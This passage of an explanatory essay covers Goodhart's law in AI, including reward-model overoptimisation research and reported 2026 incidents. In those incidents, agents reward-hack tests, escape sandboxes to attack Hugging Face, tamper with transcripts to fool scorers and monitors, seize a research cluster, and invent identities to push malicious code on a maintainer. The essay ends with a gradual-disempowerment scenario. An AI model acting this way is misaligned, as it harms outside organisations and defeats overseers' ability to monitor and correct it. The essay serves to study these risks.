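The town fits the theorem if the attributes are ln *a* and ln *b*, because ln *b* has no lower limit. Small changes to the example remove the disaster. If a law reserves one unit of *b*, real value never drops below 2.20. If residents value *a* + *b*, one good fully replaces the other, and real value stays at 10 whatever the agent does. If they value √*a* + √*b*, the worst outcome is 3.16 against a best of 4.47, a loss of 29%. An unlimited loss therefore requires the proxy to omit something that people cannot do without and that the agent can use up, as air and food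 would be. Many things that designers forget would not meet both conditions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only two of these in the proxy. Real value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. In their example, this eventually happens whichever two the designers choose.

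A proxy can also mislead by rewarding something extra. People often approve of a step because it leads to something they want, and a system that learns from their approval may treat the step as valuable in itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal and a large one for reaching the final goal. But going on to the final goal commits the agent to spending a very long time in an ordinary state, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate goal forever.

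### When the measure contains errors

Most measures are inaccurate, and some kinds of error do much less harm than others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides Goodhart's law into four effects.

The mildest is regressional. Write the proxy as P = V + X, where X is an error independent of real value V. If both follow a bell curve with mean zero, then the expected real value of something with proxy score *p* is:

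E[V | P = *p*] = *p* × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If errors vary as much as real value does, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Both are worth less than they score, but choosing the higher score still gives a better result on average, so random error of this sort cannot explain a decline.

Pursuing a measure harder can make the real result worse through the extremal effect, in which a measure tracks quality over the ordinary range but stops tracking it beyond that range. For instance, longer answers might be better when all the answers are of typical length, so a system that learns to prefer length will end up preferring answers that are far too long. The causal effect arises when the measure and quality share a cause. Well-informed writers may tend to write more, for example, but padding an answer won't make it better informed. In the adversarial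 effect, the system deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

### Where the peak lies

Gao and colleagues studied a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers optimise the chatbot for high scores from the reward model. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and compared the proxy scores with the gold scores as optimisation went on.

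They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. In both cases they measured how far the chatbot's behaviour had moved from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

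| Method | Gold score | Peak | Back to the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *d*(α − β*d*) | *d* = α/2β | *d* = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | *d*(α − β ln *d*) | *d* = e^(α/β − 1) | *d* = e^(α/β) |

The last two columns are derived from the curves using calculus. α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that benefit. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, returns to 0 at *d* = 4 and falls to −1.25 at *d* = 5. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell when to stop.

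One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a tornado, which the proxy model scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

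The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using data with *n* up to 1,000, and its predictions held for *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and a higher peak. Training the proxy models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence, though the researchers tested only two sizes of chatbot.

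Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold model is itself only a stand-in for what people want, so the curves leave out any damage caused by mistakes in people's own judgements. The formulas also imply that quality falls without limit, which is only an extrapolation from scores on written answers.

Later experiments have mostly found the same rise and fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted newer methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, even though they have no separate reward model and might have avoided the problem. Quality was judged by GPT-4's preferences. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate the decline. *Reward Hacking in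 the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. It calls this proof of Goodhart's law, but experiments on one family of methods can't prove a claim about every measure.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a piece that Gao and colleagues could not find, a clear rule for the amount of data. If developers have M comparisons and allow a divergence of K, the gain in real quality grows roughly as:

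√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M, where M is the number of comparisons, limits the gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. Developers should let K grow in step with log M. If K grows faster, they risk optimising for the proxy's mistakes. The derivation assumes that the quality of different answers is independent and follows a bell curve. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

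### Rare, enormous errors

Developers commonly penalise a system for diverging from the original model, hoping this will keep it from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows.

Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. An optimised model could raise its average score by about 15, at a divergence of only 0.15, by producing answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred. If it instead produced errors above a million one time in 100,000, it would gain the same 15 at a divergence of 0.0003. Making the errors rarer and larger can reduce the divergence as much as one likes for the same gain. With a bell curve, by contrast, producing errors of 1,000 standard deviations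 one time in a hundred would require a divergence of about 5,000.

Such a model earns an excellent score while behaving almost exactly as before, so its answers are no better on average than the original model's. The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title refers only to this lack of improvement. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of real value, and real value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises real value without limit.

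Their evidence suggests that the reward models then available fell into the safer, light-tailed case. Scores from two open models, including one with 7 billion parameters, were consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that would earn extreme scores. Using the best example 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and a gain of only about 0.026. But the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and they note that heavy tails are common in the real world, as in financial returns.

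Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, and that whatever inflated an answer's proxy score also made the answer worse. Even errors that average zero can be a problem if they depend on the quality of the answer. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, errors occur only among mediocre answers and average zero, yet the benefit of choosing the highest scores disappears as selection gets stricter, because the highest scores all belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors.

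Capping the reward would prevent heavy tails but could introduce a new fault. A trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### How much a safe goal would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closest to the stories about superintelligence. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and ask how much information about people's wishes the objective must contain to be safe. Their lower bound, in bits, is:

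(1 / *p*) × D(*v* ‖ *w*)

Here *p* is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any single outcome, *v* is the lowest acceptable real value, and *w* is close to the value people would get if the agent maximised an arbitrary objective. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities *v* and *w*. The requirement grows when arbitrary objectives lead to terrible results. It also grows when most outcomes are out of reach, because the objective must then cover a huge number of fallbacks.

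For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes. But the bound is very sensitive to its inputs, which nobody has measured. If *v* = 0.5, *w* = 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but people and language models generalise constantly. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive, though this remains the weakest part of their case.

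In their model, random behaviour is harmless because doing great damage takes skill. They also prove that, with even a little information about people's wishes, optimising some objective to some limited degree will do better than not optimising at all. They call this Goldilocks' law.

### Remedies, and where they fail

If too much optimisation is the problem, one remedy is to limit it. Gao and colleagues found that penalising divergence worked much like stopping early and reached no better gold score at a given divergence, though they cautioned that this could depend on their training settings. Stopping at the right moment requires some independent check on quality.

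Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a limit with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those that human traders take. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so for any cost *c* that is never negative:

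Expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

If human traders would cause a crash one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to describe a crash in advance.

But the guarantee assumes that the base distribution is safe, and it weakens as the agent becomes more ambitious. If only one human plan in a trillion would cure a disease, *q* must be about a trillionth to find it, and the bound then allows a trillion times the usual harm. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, since an agent that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions with *q* = 0.1 could make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. The bound doesn't guarantee any benefit either. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are heavy-tailed enough, picking at random among options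 above a very high score does no better than picking from all of them.

Penalising side effects can protect the goods that the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the remaining attributes as people do, then every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the town, an agent that starts at (2, 5) with three units unused would move to (5, 5), and real value would rise from 2.30 to 3.22. An agent that starts at (2, 8) could do nothing, because it could increase *a* only by reducing *b*. The hardest part is keeping the omitted attributes unchanged, which the proof assumes the agent can do, because the designers left out those attributes when they could not list or measure them. Practical proposals penalise change to the world in general, which raises the difficulties of measuring impact that Yudkowsky described.

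People can also revise the proxy repeatedly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest asking at each stage for whatever currently yields the most value per unit of resources, which in the town means *a* at (2, 8) and nothing further at (5, 5). They prove that this brings steady improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the agent might be wasteful, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The method also fails if the agent interferes with the revisions, which is the off-switch problem. For chatbots, Gao and colleagues estimate that training a fresh reward model in each of *k* rounds would add β*d* ln *k* to the final score, assuming that α and β stay the same.

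### From a falling curve to mass harm

The theorems describe what happens at the end of optimisation. A deployed system may never get there, or may lack the power to do much damage if it does. Suppose the town's agent starts at (5, 5) and has authority to move only one unit. However capable it is, the worst it can do is reach (6, 4), where real value is 3.18 instead of 3.22. The size of the loss depends on what people have put under the agent's control, which is an input to the theorems. The "arbitrarily low" values in these proofs also measure preference and have no fixed relation to deaths or damage.

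Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. Their theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible plan for its objective. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly maximise anything. Such a model might still behave as if it did, and Marklund and colleagues leave open what conditions would make it safe.

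## Do today's AI systems overdo their tasks?

Language models sometimes get results in ways their users would not have allowed, even when they can correctly describe what the users wanted. Researchers have measured this in controlled tests since at least 2025. In July 2026, agents being tested also broke into the computer systems of outside organisations.

Most of the evidence comes from programming tasks and security tests. In a security test, a developer or a public body asks a model to break into a practice target, often with some safeguards switched off to measure the most it can do. Because these conditions are unusual, the rates below don't carry over to ordinary use.

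### Cheating on tests

In one well-known case of reward hacking, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets again and again and never finished the course. It knew nothing about races, so it could not have known it was cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that ignorance no longer explains such behaviour.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, mainly studied OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a very fast version of a small program. Instead, o3 wrote code that looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

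How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the test. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench, or in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR attributes the difference mainly to o3 being able to read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which made loopholes easier to find and may have led o3 to look for them. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. The true rates may be higher, because each of METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs missed some cases that the other caught.

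Asking o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the request may not have made matters worse. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR thinks o3 could probably tell that this story was contrived.

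People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. METR also rarely saw people take simpler shortcuts that were unavailable to the models, such as starting the clock late.

METR called the behaviour "relatively benign" because the faulty programs usually failed in obvious ways and o3 openly described what it was doing. METR worried more about the effects of trying to eliminate it. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward any cheating that the monitor misses. METR therefore suggested using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring program, instead of penalising the model.

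The openness that reassured METR was less evident in tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026. AISI counted a model as cheating if it took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. All five models it tested cheated in some runs. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%.

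The models often did not mention cheating in their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), they often did not admit it afterwards, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Nobody can therefore rely on a model to report its own cheating. Comparing these results with METR's doesn't establish that models have become more secretive, because AISI used different tasks and models.

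Reward hacking can also be harmless. MIRI's review describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Chatbots trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, and several models came to mention creatures excessively.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began with a test called ExploitGym, which OpenAI started giving to tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without general internet access. But the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software library, and found routes to the internet.

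Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

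Many of the agents that went looking for help had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw can't be used to break into 30% to 40% of the target programs, an unintended fault in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

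Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the days the agents spent trying to deceive it did not improve their scores.

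This incident resembles Soares's story of the broom and the cauldron more closely than the others do. The agents had the correct answer but could not be sure it would count, and they kept working to remove the doubt. Unlike the broom, they did not calculate expected scores, and much of the behaviour spread from one agent to another.

METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 10 to 13 July, arose from the effort to deceive the scorer. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. Stealing answers seems to have been a weaker motive, because many agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions online more, but in both accounts the agents wanted to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying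 that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for other systems.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first accepted this as authorisation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused because they judged the attack unethical, and some tried to stop others from copying private data.

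Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. METR found disguised commands, all of them small trials, in about 7% of the transcripts. When the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to fool the automated scorer, and they did not mention people. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so a successful method would have misled them too.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools, and training rewarded this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI believes the messaging began because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks. It had taught the agents to cooperate but not to question who was giving the instructions.

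METR's findings have some unusual limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made a number of mistakes and had taken part in the attack.

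### Another set of tests that went out of bounds

On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had been testing seven models on simulated networks. They had given the agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

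Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the difference between failure and success was small in several cases.

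Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI believes deception emerged because the agent kept looking for a way to complete a hard task. Some prompts contained errors that made the task seem impossible within the rules. But the errors cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the information needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

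AISI argues that its own incident and others that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported suggest that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authority in research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

### Did the next model stay within bounds?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model leaves its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol left its scope 48.2% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra was much less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in simulated office work, such as making unauthorised payments or bypassing controls.

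On 28 September, AISI reported the opposite pattern in a different setting. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install.

The two results are compatible, because a model can learn to stop in one kind of situation and still overstep in another. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify how its test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the less favourable outside findings. The system card did describe some of them, including tests in which Astra created fake identities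 and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. The absence of failures in OpenAI's test is weak evidence about whether Astra will exceed its instructions in other situations.

### What kind of failure each case was

These cases include both reward hacking and real attempts to do the task by unauthorised means. Both are harder to blame on the agent alone when the test was broken or the sandbox was weak.

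| Case | What the agents were trying to do | What the set-up contributed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in METR's tests | Get a high score without doing the work | Visible scoring program in some tasks | Scoring exploit |
| Hugging Face attack | Find out how to deceive the scorer | Impossible tasks, weak isolation, missing monitors | Scoring exploit, pursued to excess |
| AISI's 122 runs | Retrieve the flag from a simulated network | Open internet, some faulty prompts | Excess in pursuit of the task |

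In all three cases, agents used means people would have refused. None of them simply produced too much of something people wanted, as the paper clip machine does. The Hugging Face agents come closest, since they went on for days after finding an answer that would have passed.

### A predicted danger or ordinary engineering faults?

Some researchers see these incidents as small-scale confirmation of the old argument about subgoals. OpenAI reports that some of the Hugging Face agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. Nobody had asked them to do this, and instrumental convergence predicts much the same behaviour. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember it as "the first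 true AI safety incident", according to Axios. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. The Decoder reported these cases when METR called for independent investigations of the worst ones.

Others see a company that failed to secure its tests. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance and to missed warning signs. OpenAI's own findings support much of this:

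- An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security incident in July did not know how significant this was.
- OpenAI had not switched on its chain-of-thought monitors for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.
- In a later version of the test, adding the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

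Out-Law reported that a few commentators went further and asked whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were. This is unlikely in the case of Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part in it. METR's investigators also read parts of the transcripts themselves.

Poor engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. METR's human testers had a financial incentive and rarely cheated. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. This comparison is rough, because the faulty prompts affected only some runs and most of the actions came from one agent, but it suggests that the choice of model mattered. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to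 CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

The two explanations need different fixes. Stronger isolation would block many harmful actions regardless of the agent's aim, but it would not remove the agent's tendency to overstep. OpenAI is also training agents to recognise a broken task and stop, and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. METR's 2025 warning applies to this training, because a model could learn to avoid only the behaviour that its graders can detect. An agent might also learn to stop when a test is obviously impossible but still overstep when a job is difficult.

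### How far this is from mass harm

The harm stayed small partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test, and damaging Hugging Face would not have helped. When the company cut off their access, some of the remaining agents waited for it to come back. Others turned to OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster by 19 July, so no one could have relied on this restraint.

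The agents' access mattered at least as much. They reached software, data and credentials, but no equipment that keeps people alive. The same tendency would be more dangerous with different affordances and permissions, to use Stix and colleagues' terms. An agent that invents false identities to get code approved could do more damage if the approval controlled a hospital's systems. AISI's incident shows that an agent can attempt such deception, but it is not evidence that the attempt would work against an institution with stronger checks.

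The Hugging Face agents also depended on computers that OpenAI was paying for. Many of their runs ended at the same time on 12 July, and the attack faded. METR could not establish why the runs ended. To continue, the agents would have needed somewhere else to run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers work done before the attack, concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going once people are looking for it, and neither amounts to mass harm.

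The agents were not especially well organised either. They ignored one another's requests to pause, interfered with one another's work and never found a general way to deceive the scorer. These failings offered some protection, which better coordination would reduce. OpenAI expects other developers' models to reach comparable abilities soon.

In both the OpenAI and AISI incidents, people regained control, but they were slow to notice the problem. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of discovering the unsanctioned behaviour, which had begun three days earlier. At OpenAI, agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, and the security alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's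 actions during a test.

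## How could a government lose control by handing its decisions to AI?

The agents in the 2026 incidents used access that nobody had meant to give them. A government could lose control without any break-in, because ministers and officials would hand over the access themselves, and each handover might be reasonable at the time.

The argument has five steps. On average, AI gives better or cheaper advice than people do. Rivals adopt it, which puts a government that holds back at a disadvantage. The staff who could check the AI's advice leave or fall out of practice. People start to judge the system by figures that the system itself produces. Overruling it then becomes difficult and eventually impractical.

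### An invented ministry

A hypothetical Ministry of Housing decides which families qualify for a state-owned flat. It receives 30,000 applications a month, and each of its 1,500 officials handles 20.

- Year 1: The ministry buys an AI system that recommends yes or no. In a fair trial, the system gets 95% of applications right and officials get 90% right. Officials still make every decision.
- Year 2: Other ministries have cut their costs with similar systems, and the finance minister refuses to pay for slower work at Housing. Officials now look only at refusals.
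- Year 4: The ministry has 300 officials left and has closed its training school. The newer ones have never decided an application alone, and automation bias leads them to accept nearly every recommendation.
- Year 5: To save money, the ministry ends a yearly survey in which inspectors visited families. It now estimates homelessness from the system's own records.
- Year 6: The system counts more and more families who are sleeping on relatives' floors as housed. Recorded homelessness falls, and the minister takes the credit.
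- Year 8: A new minister hears a different story from charities and orders the system off. The 90 remaining officials can handle 1,800 applications a month, so the backlog grows by 28,200 a month. Training replacements would take two years, and by then the backlog would exceed 675,000. After three weeks she switches the system back on.

The developers had trained the system to reduce recorded homelessness, and relabelling a homeless family costs less than housing it. Nobody acted in bad faith, and the system had no plan to gain power. The minister always had the legal right to switch it off, but her predecessors had dismissed the staff she needed to use that right.

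One ministry in this position is not a catastrophe, because the government could borrow officials from elsewhere or rebuild the ministry at great expense. The government would lose control permanently only if the same thing happened in the institutions that could otherwise help it recover.

### How checking loses its value

Suppose the system stays 95% accurate while the officials get worse, and each official decides without seeing the system's recommendation. Because the answer is always yes or no, exactly one of them is wrong whenever an official and the system disagree.

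| Officials' accuracy | Applications on which they disagree | System's mistakes that officials flag | Chance that the official is right in a disagreement | How many times worse the system's mistake must be before overruling pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 90% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 70% | 32% | 70% | 11% | 8.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 19 |

In the top row, the official is right and the system wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of applications. The reverse happens in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%. A minister who always sided with the official would therefore make more mistakes than one who always sided with the system, even in year 1. But the disagreements were worth reviewing carefully, because the 14% of applications where the two disagreed contained nine in ten of the system's mistakes.

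At 70% accuracy, reviewers would have to study more than twice as many applications to find fewer mistakes. At 50%, the officials are guessing, so their disagreement is no evidence that the system is wrong. As the last column shows, a minister might still overrule a system that is probably right if its mistake would be much worse than the official's. Overruling it becomes harder to justify as the officials lose their skill.

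The calculation assumes that officials and the system make mistakes independently. Officials who learned the job from the system would share its blind spots, so their checks on it could be weaker than the table shows.

### Other versions of the story

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a well-known early version. His first scenario depends on the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals they cannot. For instance, trial and error works well for reducing reported crime, but much less well for preventing crime. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals.

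In Christiano's scenario, people notice the problem at first and correct the proxies. As the world grows more complicated, they need AI to help make these corrections, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. Eventually millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt to fix the problem. Christiano expects real disagreement about whether anything is wrong, since people would be getting richer for a while. A second scenario in the same post, in which systems seek influence for its own sake, is closer to a takeover.

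80,000 Hours' *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* retells the first scenario with AI policymakers that raise measured wellbeing and AI police that reduce complaints. The police systems could succeed by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. People correct the systems until the systems learn to prevent correction. This last step requires a much stronger assumption than anything in the housing example, where the minister could press the off switch but doing so would have caused too much harm.

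Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web", in which firms adopt software that does managers' jobs and the most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another. They produce cheap goods in abundance, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. In one variant, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. By then, shutting the companies down would mean civil war against them and the people who depend on them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

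Critch mainly argues that it hardly matters which firm or profession automates first, because competition pushes the others to automate too. Fixing one company's AI would therefore not be enough. But the scenario also depends on the companies' aims having drifted from what people want. A company that faithfully served its owners would have reason to preserve the air they breathe, although each company might leave that to the others.

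Delegation plays a smaller part in the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability build up until society collapses, and she compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the scenario Kasirzadeh built on this idea, which combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly argues that interacting harms could do much more damage than the same harms would do separately. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that no AI resembles the paper clip machine. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves out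 benefits such as better cyber defence, so his account doesn't show whether the harms would outweigh them.

A state could collapse under accumulated harms, or it could run smoothly without its citizens. A 2025 paper gives the most developed account of the second outcome.

### Why governments serve their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI supplies the work instead, both kinds of influence could weaken, even if no AI system seeks power.

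Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways a state depends on its people. One is tax revenue, which gives a government a reason to educate people and keep them productive. Suppose taxes on people's work provide 80 of every 100 units of revenue. A policy that ruins a tenth of the workforce then costs the treasury 8 units. If taxes on AI profits provide most of the revenue and taxes on people's work only 5 units, the same policy costs half a unit.

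Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", whose revenue comes largely from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Conversely, the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers has encouraged states to extend schooling and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations.

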